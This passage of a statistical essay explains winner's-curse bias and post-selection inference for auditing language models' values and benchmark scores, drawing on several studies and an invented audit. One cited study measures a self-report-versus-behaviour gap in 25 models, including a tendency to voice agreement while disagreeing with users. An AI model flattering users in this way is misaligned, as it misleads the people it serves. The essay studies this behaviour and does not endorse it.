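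*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Han trained the model to write shorter, plainer Korean, then trained it further for safety, and tested it after each stage on KoBBQ, a benchmark of social bias. KoBBQ's ambiguous questions ask which of two people did something when the text does not say, so the correct answer is "unknown". A wrong answer names either the person who fits a stereotype or the one who does not.

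Among the questions that the model answered by naming someone, the stereotyped share rose from 86% before safety training to 93% after it. The counts for all 8,139 ambiguous questions do not show the increase in prejudice that this rise alone suggests.

| Outcome | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 6,519 | 7,416 |
| Stereotyped answer | 1,397 | 535 |
| Counter-stereotyped answer | 223 | 40 |
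| Unreadable output | 0 | 148 |

Safety training turned 827 of the 1,397 stereotyped answers into "unknown". It produced only 11 stereotyped answers to questions where the model had previously said "unknown". The stereotyped share rose because the model gave up a larger proportion of its counter-stereotyped answers, 168 of 223. The two versions also answered very different sets of questions. Both answered only 35% of the questions that at least one of them answered. On these 564 questions, the stereotyped share was 93.4% before safety training and 92.9% after it.

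Han separates the two effects with an identity. Let A be the share of questions that the model answers, L the stereotyped share among those answers, and S = A × L the share of all questions that receive a stereotyped answer. With 0 for before and 1 for after:

S₁ − S₀ = L₀(A₁ − A₀) + A₁(L₁ − L₀)

If unreadable outputs count as unanswered, safety training lowered S by 10.6 points. Answering less often contributed −11.1 points, and the higher share among answers contributed +0.5. Han also compared trained versions with the original model. Across 17 such comparisons, the answer rate contributed between −13.4 and +1.5 points, while the share's contribution never exceeded half a point.

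These figures show that what users see changed, but not whether the model's underlying preference did. As Han points out, safety training determined which questions stayed in the denominator. Even the comparison on shared questions covers only those the model still answered after that training.

The safest practice in a value audit is to report endorsements, rejections and refusals as shares of all draws. Counting unclear answers first as rejections and then as endorsements gives a lower and an upper limit for the endorsement rate. In *GYROval*, refusals and unreadable outputs made up about 2% of answers, so the overall limits would be only about 2 points apart. Guessing what unclear answers mean is risky. Han recovered a choice from 42 of the 148 unreadable outputs, and 34 of these choices were stereotyped.

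### When the selected model's luck prevents false approvals

In all the cases so far, noise makes the auditor's conclusion less trustworthy. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, found a case where noise makes one kind of error less likely. The winner's curse is the overestimate that results from reporting the highest of several noisy estimates without correction. Chen and Li consider a developer who scores several versions of a model on the same items, keeps the highest-scoring one (the parent), and trains an update of it (the child). The developer then wants to know whether the child is better than the parent.

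Scoring the child on the items that selected the parent saves money, because the parent's answers already exist. With a budget of 256 new answers, the developer can compare the two models on 256 old items but on only 128 new ones. The parent's score on the old items is probably too high, however. Let O_P be the difference between the parent's accuracy on the selection items and its accuracy on an independent test, and O_C the same difference for the child. Then:

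gain on selection items − gain on independent test = O_C − O_P

The measured improvement is the child's score minus the parent's, so the parent's luck reduces it. If the child inherits only part of that luck, the old items understate its improvement. In the experiments with Mistral-7B, the parent's excess (O_P) averaged 3.27 points and the child's (O_C) averaged 1.52, so the old items understated the gain by 1.75 points. Across the main groups of experiments, the parent's excess ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 points. A developer who quoted a selected model's winning score would overstate its accuracy by that amount.

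A bias in the average doesn't by itself limit how often a bad update passes. Chen and Li therefore use an exact version of McNemar's test, which considers only the items on which parent and child differ. Let b be the number of repairs (parent wrong, child right) and c the number of regressions (parent right, child wrong). If the two models are equally accurate, each difference is equally likely to be a repair or a regression, as in a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

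p = 2^−(b+c) × Σ C(b+c, r), summed from r = b to b + c

The developer approves the update if p ≤ 0.05. With no regressions, the update needs at least five repairs to pass, because five give p = 1/32 and four give p = 1/16.

Selection cannot raise the false approval rate above 5%, because each repair requires the parent to have been wrong. Changing a regression into a repair makes approval more likely, but it also lowers the parent's score and so its chance of being selected. A high number of repairs is therefore no more likely among selected parents than it would be without selection. Chen and Li prove this for the whole tail of the distribution, however strongly the candidate models' errors correlate.

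The proof needs several assumptions:

- The items are independent draws from one population.
- Selection and testing use the same right-or-wrong scoring.
- The developer always keeps the highest scorer and settles ties by a fixed rule.
- The developer fixes the recipe for each possible update before seeing the selection scores.

The last condition matters because choosing among children brings back the ordinary winner's curse. In one constructed example with 19 items, each of two children has a 2.8% chance of false approval, but choosing the one with the higher score raises the chance to 5.3%.

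Chen and Li tested the method on bank customers' queries and on word inflection in Finnish and Turkish. Each trial used 256 items to select one of three parents. Half of the updates used balanced training data and were meant to help. The other half used narrow or repetitive data and were meant to cause forgetting or overfitting.

| Approval rule | Bank queries: helpful / harmful updates approved | Average accuracy gain | Inflection: helpful / harmful updates approved | Average accuracy gain |
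|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test, reusing old items | 22 of 24 / 0 of 24 | 5.37 points | 26 of 32 / 1 of 32 | 4.51 points |
| Exact test, new items only | 21 of 24 / 0 of 24 | 5.14 points | 28 of 32 / 0 of 32 | 4.74 points |
| Any higher score, reusing old items | 24 of 24 / 0 of 24 | 5.87 points | 32 of 32 / 4 of 32 | 5.23 points |

Only one "harmful" update passed the exact test with old items, and it improved accuracy by 1.86 points on the independent test. Reusing items did not clearly beat using new ones in either experiment. It did better in 112 earlier trials, where all the updates helped and the budget was tight. The test approved 99 of those updates with old items and 86 with new ones. Approving every update that scored higher than its parent gave the largest average gains, but three of the four harmful updates this rule let through lowered accuracy on the independent test. The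 parent's luck protects against harmful updates, but it also makes good updates harder to approve.

### Testing for a decline

A stability audit usually tests for the opposite, whether something got worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the same exact test for this purpose. They count how often an original model was right and a cheaper-to-run version was wrong, and can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. Their false alarm rate stays at or below 5% because they compare against a fixed original model that was not chosen for its score on the test items.

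If the baseline had to win, Chen and Li's argument works against the auditor. A regression can occur only where the baseline answer was right, and right answers also make a baseline more likely to be selected. Selection therefore makes regressions more common, and the false alarm rate is no longer limited to 5%.

In the invented audit, suppose the auditor pairs each of the roughly 200 baseline draws from the selected items with a retest draw for the same item. Even if the model hasn't changed, about 35 pairs will go from endorsement to rejection and about 12 the other way. The exact test gives a p-value below 0.001 for those counts. At a 5% threshold, an auditor using this test would find a decline in roughly nine out of ten audits of an unchanged model.

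Selecting the weakest items and testing them for decline makes false alarms rare again, because the items' bad luck at baseline makes a further fall harder to detect. For the same reason, the test rarely detects real declines. Missing a real improvement usually does little harm when a developer is approving an upgrade, but for an auditor looking for eroding values, missing a real decline may be a more serious error than a false alarm.

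## Intervals and tests that stay valid after selection

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, but, like an ordinary significance test, it assumes that the auditor chose the item in advance. Statisticians have developed several kinds of interval that remain valid after selection, which are wider than ordinary intervals and differ in what they guarantee.

### How often an ordinary interval misses

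Suppose an auditor has K independent, normally distributed estimates with the same true value and the same standard error. The auditor picks the highest and reports it plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval contains the true value if the highest of the K errors lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The highest error is below a given number only if all K errors are, so

coverage = Φ(1.96)^K − Φ(−1.96)^K

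Suppose K estimates have independent, normally distributed errors and the same true value. An ordinary 95% interval around the largest estimate contains the true value 95% of the time for K = 1, 78% for K = 10, 28% for K = 50 and 8% for K = 100. In nearly all the misses for these larger K, the whole interval lies above the true value.

The problem is smaller when the candidates really differ, because luck then has less effect on which one wins. In simulations by Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026, *Inference conditional on selection*), ordinary 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in under 1% of datasets when the candidates did not differ, in 78% when they differed moderately, and in 89% when one clearly stood out.

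In the invented audit, half of the variance in the observed rates is real, so the failure is milder. The exact binomial interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any item chosen in advance, but for about 91% of the selected items. The misses are concentrated among the highest scores. The interval contains the true rate for 96% of the items endorsed 18 times out of 20, 89% of those endorsed 19 times, and only 66% of those endorsed all 20 times. The textbook formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) does much worse, with coverage of about 54% across the selected items. Part of this shortfall is unrelated to selection, since the formula is inaccurate near 1 and gives 20 out of 20 an interval of zero width.

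### Three guarantees

One remedy is to make the intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them are correct at once. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) does this for regression, where an analyst chooses which explanatory variables to keep, and its intervals hold however the analyst chose. For a list of value items, the simplest version is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error among the items, as with the unanimous items earlier. With 100 items, each gets a 99.95% interval. The guarantee covers any item on the list, however it was picked, so it suits an auditor who read through the results and chose the striking ones without a written rule.

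A weaker guarantee covers the selected items on average. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the false coverage rate, which Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced in 2005. This rate is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. With independent items and a fixed threshold, an auditor who selects R of m items can hold the rate at 5% by giving each selected item an interval with an error rate of 0.05 × R/m. If ten of 100 items pass, each needs a 99.5% interval. This guarantee suits an auditor who wants to know how many of the intervals in a table are likely to be wrong.

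Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, argue that inference should be valid given the selection that actually happened. Among all the audits in which a particular item passes, its interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Such an interval estimates how strong a value is, given that it is in the report because it scored high.

The difference matters most when the wrong item is selected. Neufeld and colleagues simulated candidates with a standard error of 1, one with a true value of 4 and the rest with a true value of 0, and again used 90% intervals. With the Bonferroni correction, the selected candidate's interval contained its true value 98% of the time overall. It did so every time the best candidate was selected, but only 81% of the time when another was. In those cases, the ordinary interval never contained the true value. An auditor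 who selects the wrong value is therefore also more likely to misstate its strength, even with an interval that is valid on average.

A conditional guarantee implies the corresponding average one, but an average guarantee need not hold for any particular selection. An auditor needs the conditional kind to name one value in a headline, but not to say only that "the ten strongest values average about 0.8". Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional guarantees but accept that others may not, partly because such guarantees can leave almost no power to detect anything, as the invented audit shows.

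### Conditional inference step by step

Conditional inference has three steps.

1. Write the selection event as an inequality. In the invented audit, an item passes if X ≥ 18.
2. Truncate the distribution of the data at that inequality. Counts below 18 are now impossible, and the probabilities of 18, 19 and 20 have to add up to 1.
3. Invert the test. For each possible true rate, check whether the observed count would be surprising under the truncated distribution. The interval consists of the rates for which it would not be.

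For the second step, let o = (1 − p)/p be the odds that a draw rejects the value. There are 190 ways to place two rejections among 20 draws and 20 ways to place one. The chances of 18, 19 and 20 endorsements, given that the item passed, are therefore in the ratio

190o² : 20o : 1

| True rate | 18 of 20, given a pass | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 0.70 | 78% | 19% | 2% |
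| 0.90 | 42% | 40% | 18% |

The auditor learns very little about the true rate of an item that passes with exactly 18, because 18 is the most likely passing count for all three of these rates. Among items that pass, a count of 18 becomes more likely as the true rate falls. An item with a true rate near zero would almost never pass, but if it did, its count would almost certainly be 18.

The conditional maximum-likelihood estimate is the true rate p that makes the observed count most probable, given that the item passed. For 20 of 20, the estimate is 1. For 19 of 20, the conditional probability is highest when 190o² = 1, where o = (1 − p)/p, which gives o ≈ 0.073 and p ≈ 0.932. With one endorsement fewer, 18 of 20, the estimate drops to 0 because the conditional probability of that count keeps rising as p falls toward 0.

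The third step gives the intervals. The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would have that probability.

| Endorsements | Ordinary exact interval | Conditional estimate | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.683 to 0.988 | 0 | 0 to 0.987 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.751 to 0.999 | 0.932 | 0.194 to 0.999 |
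| 20 of 20 | 0.832 to 1 | 1 | 0.713 to 1 |

The upper limits hardly move, because selection can only have made the baseline look too strong. For an item at the threshold, the lower limit disappears. The interval is valid, but no auditor would believe its lower end, because an item with a true rate of 0.10 would pass about once in six quadrillion attempts. Conditional inference does not account for how rare that is, because its guarantee has to hold among the items that pass at every true rate, however rarely they pass.

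The same approach gives a test for change. Let Y be the number of endorsements in 20 retest draws. If the true rate has not changed, the total t = X + Y contains all the information about that rate, and the way the total divides between the two occasions no longer depends on it:

P(X = x, given t and X ≥ 18) is proportional to C(20, x) × C(20, t − x), for x = 18, 19, 20

Without the truncation, the truncated test is Fisher's exact test. If an item falls from 19 endorsements to 13, Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.022, but the truncated test gives 0.19. A fall from 20 to 12 is still significant under the truncated test, at 0.014. But an item with 18 endorsements at baseline always gets a p-value of 1, even if the model rejects the value in all 20 retest draws, because 18 is the lowest count that the selection rule allows.

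The selected items are more informative together. Suppose six items pass with 18 endorsements, three with 19 and one with 20. Their observed rates average 0.925. If they all had the same true rate, the estimate from the truncated distribution would be about 0.84, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.93. The expected average of the selected items' true rates is 0.81. The common-rate assumption is false here, and Bayesian estimates replace it with a distribution of true rates. But even this crude pooled estimate is far more useful than ten separate estimates, six of which are 0.

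### Choosing the top value instead of using a threshold

Most of the theory concerns normally distributed data and more complicated selection rules. Jason Lee, Dennis Sun and colleagues made it practical in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013). The lasso is a regression method that keeps a few explanatory variables and sets the coefficients of the others to zero. They showed that the datasets leading to a given choice of variables, with given signs, are exactly those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

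Ay ≤ b

These datasets form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. To get an interval for one coefficient, the analyst holds the rest of the data fixed, which reduces the inequalities to a lower and an upper limit on that coefficient's estimate. The estimate therefore follows a normal distribution truncated at those limits, and the analyst can invert the test as before.

Picking the top-ranked value is a simple case, since "item i came first" means Yᵢ was at least as large as every other Yⱼ. If the runner-up scored l, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below l. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, use this to build intervals and estimates for options chosen for scoring best, such as the job-training programme with the largest estimated effect on earnings. Their estimates are median-unbiased, meaning they are too high as often as too low.

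The effect of the correction depends on the winner's lead. The following figures come from the truncated normal distribution and are in standard errors.

| Lead over the runner-up | Median-unbiased estimate, relative to the observed score | 95% interval, relative to the observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0 | −2.0 to +2.0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −3.9 to +1.9 |
| 0.1 | −6.8 | −37 to +1.0 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but a narrow winner gets an interval too wide to be useful for most purposes, for the same reason as the item with exactly 18 endorsements. If the true value were far below the runner-up's score, a winning score would nearly always be just above the runner-up's, so the auditor's narrow win can't rule out very low true values. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) recount in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that other statisticians have proved that the expected length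 of these intervals is infinite.

### Shorter intervals for narrow winners

Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid for people who need validity only on average. It uses a small part of the permitted error, say 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, to build intervals that cover all candidates at once. It then applies the conditional correction, assuming those wide intervals contain the true values. The final interval can't extend beyond the wide one, so a narrow win no longer produces absurd lower limits. The interval for a clear winner is slightly wider, because the auditor has already used part of the permitted error.

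Zrnic and Fithian avoid dividing the error in this way. Their "zoom correction" starts from intervals for all candidates but concentrates on those that could plausibly have won. For any hypothetical set of true values, let Δⱼ be the distance of candidate j below the best one. Each candidate gets a margin of error equal to

max(r, Δⱼ/2)

where r is the smallest number that keeps the chance of any miss at 5% or less. Candidates far below the top get wide margins that use up almost none of the error, which leaves more of it for the close competitors and makes r smaller. The interval for the winner contains the values that are compatible with the data under some such set. It approaches the ordinary interval as the winner's lead grows. The method also works for estimates that depend on each other or are not normally distributed.

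The zoom correction would help little in the invented audit. With 20 draws per item, the standard error is close to 0.1 and r would be about 0.35, so practically all items would fall within 0.7 of the strongest and count as competitors. The correction's guarantee also holds only on average. In a simulation with normal data, Bakshi and colleagues found that it did not keep its stated coverage for the particular winner selected.

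Randomising the selection can preserve the conditional guarantee without the enormous intervals. Bakshi and colleagues do not always take the k highest-scoring candidates. They draw a set E of k candidates with a probability that rises steeply with its total score s(E):

P(E) is proportional to exp( s(E) / (τσ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the total scores over all possible sets, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Because the analyst wrote this rule, they know the exact probability of selection for any data and can correct for it without describing all the datasets that lead to the same choice. They can also limit the expected loss in selection quality in advance. If τ is at most q divided by the logarithm of the number of possible sets, the expected loss in total score is at most q times σ. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100, so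 the logarithm is 30.5, and a limit of q = 0.1 requires a temperature of about 0.003.

In their simulation, selecting with this rule worked almost as well as taking the top scorers. The randomised intervals were about one-sixth as long as the polyhedral ones. They were also shorter than those from the zoom correction, despite having a stronger guarantee.

A cruder form of randomisation shows why this works. Suppose the invented auditor retests every item with 18 or more endorsements and gives each other item a 2% chance of being retested too, which adds about two items. An item with a low true rate is now much more likely to enter the report through that 2% chance, with a count such as 9 or 12, than by reaching 18 through luck. A count of 18 is therefore evidence against a low rate again. The lower limit for an item with 18 endorsements rises from 0 to 0.53, and the conditional guarantee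 still holds.

The next table compares the lower limits of 95% intervals for the invented audit, assuming that ten items pass. The hybrid column shows results from a version of the method adapted to counts, which allocates a tenth of the allowed error to the first step. All the upper limits are about 0.99 or higher.

| Endorsements | Ordinary | All 100 items at once | Average over the selected | Conditional | Hybrid | Conditional, with 2% lottery |
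|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The lottery does nearly as well as the average-coverage intervals for the barely selected items and just as well for the unanimous ones, and it gives a stronger guarantee. But two auditors with the same data can report different items. The auditor also has to fix the 2% before looking at the results and give the lottery items the same kind of interval as the others.

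All the conditional methods need an explicit selection rule. An auditor who chose values by browsing the results can't write that rule as an inequality, but can either compute intervals that hold for all items at once or use data held back from the browsing.

### Searching for the prompt that scores best

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. Developers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated this practice using 500 questions and prompts that all had a true accuracy of 59.6%. The simulation compared the best score from between 3 and 50 prompts on one system with the best score from 3 prompts on an equally good rival.

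| Prompts tried | Average overstatement of accuracy | How often the system beat its equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The overstatement grows slowly, but it still decides the ranking almost every time. For the same reason, an auditor who tries 50 wordings of a value item on one model and three on another would find the first model's "strongest expression" of the value stronger.

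The paper's remedy, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts after the search, then repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two. One part determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other measures accuracy. The intervals account for chance variation in both parts. The weights change smoothly with the scores because a rule that takes only the best prompt can switch abruptly between prompts with similar scores. In a simulation with two prompts, 95% intervals for the abrupt rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when one prompt was slightly better. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

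The main experiment tested all 176 combinations of eleven open-weight models, two subjects (mathematics and law) from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, two prompt-search methods, and four search budgets. Reporting the best prompt's score overstated the reference value by between 1.0 and 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

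The comparison favors SIREN, however, because the reference value is the accuracy of SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting used, that rule weights every prompt on the shortlist almost equally. A prompt with 30% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 25%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and a good prompt's true accuracy can exceed it.

Another method in the same experiment helps to separate merit from luck by choosing the best prompt on one half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten such splits. The best-prompt scores exceeded these estimates by only 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. This gap is a better estimate of the winner's curse here, though it may still be slightly high, because choosing with half the questions finds the best prompt less reliably. For mathematics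 with random search, about 0.8 of the reported 3.1 points are luck, and about 2.3 are the chosen prompts' real advantage over the shortlist average.

An audit can estimate how strongly the model endorses a value either under the wording that brought it out most or under a typical wording from the list. The second estimate needs much less correction for selection because it is an average over the wordings, whereas the first uses a wording chosen for its high result.

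### When the number of attempts is hidden

All of these corrections require the number of candidates. A developer may test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best, so an outsider sees a single score and its lead over a rival. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on one comparison platform before releasing the best.

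Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden attempts a developer could have made with the published lead still being significant. Under a Bonferroni correction, this is the 0.05 significance level divided by the lead's p-value. A lead of 2.61 standard errors has a one-sided p-value of 0.0045, and 0.05/0.0045 is about 11, so the lead remains significant if the developer tried up to 11 versions.

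That figure is cautious, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right. Strongly correlated attempts offer fewer chances of a lucky maximum. If k versions are no better than the rival, the chance that the best of them leads by more than m is

P(lead > m) = average over G of [ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ) )^k ]

Scores have a standard deviation of 1, G is the part of the luck that all versions share, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. If ρ is close to 1, the versions' scores rise and fall together, so extra attempts hardly matter. For one typical rival, 27 correlated versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on ρ.

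The correlation is hard to determine even with full data. In a family of five versions of a small Qwen model, it was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the score used in the ranking. That score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The small benchmark produced 91% of the chance variation in the combined score, and the versions agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects, instead of single questions, as the random units in the larger benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.92. An auditor who combines a long questionnaire with a few dilemmas would face the same difficulty.

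They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Only three leads were significant before any correction for hidden attempts, so sampling noise alone was enough to put nearly all the claims in doubt. With 27 hidden versions and a correlation of at least 0.56, one of the three remained significant after the Bonferroni correction, but the correlation-based method could not be applied to it. The other two were not significant under either method.

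The top-ranked model was one of those two, with the lead of 2.61 standard errors. That lead survives a correction for 27 attempts only if the correlation between the model's hidden versions is at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimated quantities. Nobody outside the company can check that correlation. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model had a lead of 3.01 standard errors, which survived every version of the correction.

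A surviving lead shows only that at least one of the developer's versions is better than the rival, and that version may not be the published one. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of versions before seeing any scores, so it doesn't cover a developer who uses each result to design the next version.

The Bonferroni calculation also applies to value audits, where the hidden attempts might be other question lists, thresholds or pressure prompts. A decline with a p-value of 0.02 would remain significant with up to two attempts in total, and one with a p-value of 0.001 with up to 50. The p-value must already account for the selection of items within each attempt. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed them before seeing any results. An auditor can publish the same information for the prompts and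 items tried.

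## Selecting on one part of the data and measuring on another

In sample splitting, the auditor selects items with one part of the data and measures them with another. Conditional inference uses all the data for both steps, but its confidence intervals become very wide for items that barely passed selection. Splitting leaves less data for each step but lets the auditor use ordinary confidence intervals.

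### Why the second part is unbiased

Let X₁ be the number of endorsements an item gets in the selection draws, and X₂ the number it gets in later draws. For an item with a given true rate, the two sets of draws are independent, so

P(X₂ = x, given X₁ ≥ c) = P(X₂ = x)

Passing through luck doesn't change an item's true rate, so new draws still come from that rate. The rate observed in the new draws therefore equals the true rate on average, and an ordinary exact 95% interval around it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for each selected item. In the invented audit, an item that passed with 18 of 20 had a conditional interval from 0 to 0.987. If the model endorses that item in 16 of 20 new draws, the ordinary interval runs from 0.56 to 0.94.

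This argument does not depend on the selection rule, so splitting also works for an auditor who chose values by browsing the baseline, as Neufeld and colleagues point out.

### The design for a value audit

A stability audit with splitting needs three sets of draws.

1. Ask all the items and select the strongest.
2. Fix the list, then ask the selected items again without any change. This is the fresh baseline.
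3. Ask them under the changed condition. This is the retest.

The auditor compares only the last two. If p̂ᵢ′ is the observed rate in the fresh baseline, the reported change is

D′ = average over S of (q̂ᵢ − p̂ᵢ′)

The selection used neither rate, so both errors average zero and D′ equals the real change on average. If nothing has changed in the invented audit, the 11-point fall now appears between the selection scores and the fresh baseline, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the retest.

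The auditor must not select again on the fresh baseline, because keeping only the items that reach 18 of 20 again would bring the bias back. When the changed condition is pressure or a rewording, mixing the fresh baseline and the retest in random order within one session also helps, so that a provider's update affects both equally.

### What has to be independent

New draws remove only the luck that differs between draws. What else must be new depends on the claim.

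| Claim | What must be new after selection | Luck this removes |
|---|---|---|
| The model endorses this exact prompt at this rate | Draws | Sampling |
| The model endorses this value however it is phrased | Wordings | Phrasing that happened to favour the value |
| The endorsement lasts | Dates | The state of the model and its servers on one day |
| Strong values in general hold up | Items about other values | The choice of items |

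Wording is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose again that a quarter of the variance in the invented true rates comes from each item's wording. The ten selected items average 0.812 under their original wordings but should average only 0.784 under new ones. If an auditor uses the old wordings for the fresh baseline and new ones for the retest, an unchanged model's average will fall by nearly 3 points, despite the split. The fresh baseline therefore needs new wordings too. A test of pressure can reuse those wordings in the retest, but a test of rewording needs a separate new set for each measurement. Because selection favored neither set, the auditor learns more from how much an item's rate varies between wordings than from the average change.

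Splitting the items instead of the draws doesn't work for claims about particular values. If the auditor selects from items 1 to 50, the answers to items 51 to 100 contain no information about the selected ones. Splitting the items is the right approach for claims about a method. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges that check clinical notes for missing facts, and searched automatically for better prompts for them. Notes on the same consultation share facts, so the researchers kept all notes on a consultation on the same side of the split. The search used 65 consultations, and the held-out results come from 151 pairs of notes on 47 others, set aside before the search. An auditor who tunes a pressure prompt on some values and wants to claim that it works on values in general should likewise keep all the items about one value on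 the same side.

New draws also don't correct errors in the scoring. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a score meant to detect when one of two models refuses a request and the other doesn't. The score used only the first 50 characters of each answer. It agreed almost perfectly with a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters (0.985, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly at all with a judgment of the complete answers (0.592). If a keyword rule wrongly counts a polite opening as an endorsement, it will make that error in both the selection draws and the fresh baseline.

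### A questionnaire in two halves

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how much a split by draws can establish. In this large study, 25 models rated 240 statements about their own behaviour, such as that they tend to express agreement when they disagree with a user. Each model rated every statement 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

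Contreras used runs 1 to 15 to select 100 of the statements and group them into five scales, such as deference and verbosity, and used runs 16 to 30 for confirmation. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the statements in a scale rank the models. Across the five scales, it ranged from 0.930 to 0.974 when the data included the selection runs and from 0.931 to 0.972 in the confirmation runs alone. The models' scores in the two sets of runs correlated at 0.965 or more.

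Sampling luck therefore had almost no influence on which statements were kept. This is plausible because each model's score on a statement averages 15 runs. But both halves used the same wordings and the same 25 models, and Contreras collected all the ratings within about a week. The selection favoured statements whose ratings varied together across those 25 models. If some of that pattern was due to chance in which models were included, it would appear just as clearly in the second half as in the first.

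Contreras tested for this by leaving out one developer at a time. At least 90 of the 100 statements always stayed on their original scale, but the verbosity scale changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. Contreras did not test paraphrased statements. The models' ranking on multiple-choice scenarios about the same themes was unrelated to their ratings, with an average correlation of −0.07. The ratings also had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's judgments of how the models behaved. The confirmation half shows that the scores are steady for these statements in this format. An auditor who wants to know whether they hold more widely has to split the data by something other than runs.

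### The price in the invented audit

Suppose the auditor splits the 20 baseline draws of each item into ten for selection and ten for the fresh baseline. The reliability of the selection scores falls from 20/40 = 1/2 to 10/30 = 1/3, so the selected items have less extreme true scores.

The size of the loss follows from the regression formula, by which the selected items' true lead over the average is r times their measured lead. Animal breeders use the same formula, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to AI systems that repeatedly choose among changes to themselves. For roughly bell-shaped scores and a fixed share of items selected, the measured lead is k standard deviations of the observed rates, where k depends only on the share. That standard deviation is σ/√r, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates. So:

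true lead = r × k × σ/√r = kσ√r

Going from r = 1/2 to r = 1/3 multiplies the true lead by √(2/3), or 0.82. The lead shrinks slightly more in the invented audit because counts out of ten often tie. About six items reach 10 of 10 and another 15 reach 9 of 10, so an auditor who wants ten items must pick four of those 15 at random. The ten items have an average true rate of 0.785, compared with 0.812 when the auditor selects on all 20 draws. If the auditor kept the 0.90 threshold instead, about 21 items would qualify, with an average true rate of 0.776.

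The fresh baseline is also noisier with only ten draws per item. The next table compares four ways to run the audit, each with ten selected items and 20 retest draws per item.

| Design | Answers in total | Average true rate of the ten | False fall | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select on 20 draws and reuse them as the baseline | 2,200 | 0.812 | 11 points | 3 points |
| Split the 20 draws, ten and ten | 2,200 | 0.785 | None | 5 points |
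| Select on 18 draws, then take 20 new ones for the ten items | 2,200 | 0.806 | None | 4 points |
| Select on 20 draws, then take 20 new ones for the ten items | 2,400 | 0.812 | None | 4 points |

A common objection to splitting is that it wastes data, and the second design does. The auditor sets aside ten draws for each of 100 items but uses them for only ten items, so 900 of the 1,000 reserved answers go unused. Selecting first and asking for new answers afterwards avoids nearly all of this waste. The third design uses no more answers than the original audit, and the values it selects are less than a point weaker. The fourth uses 9% more answers and selects values that are just as strong as the original audit's.

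The objection is stronger when new answers are unavailable. Two of the four models in Facchini's repeated audit had been retired within a year, and an outsider may have only a published dataset. Splitting is also inefficient when the strongest values stand out so clearly that a few draws would have identified them. It discards the remaining selection draws, whereas conditional inference would use them to help measure those values.

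### The same steps scored on new draws

Atri and Luo (2026), in *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, scored one kind of selection in several ways. They took chains of reasoning that models had already written, cut each into at most 12 segments, and had the model restart from every eligible step. They rated each step by the share of its continuations that reached a correct answer. They then selected the best step in each chain, or the best two in the longest chains, and compared the success rate of the selected steps with the average over all eligible steps.

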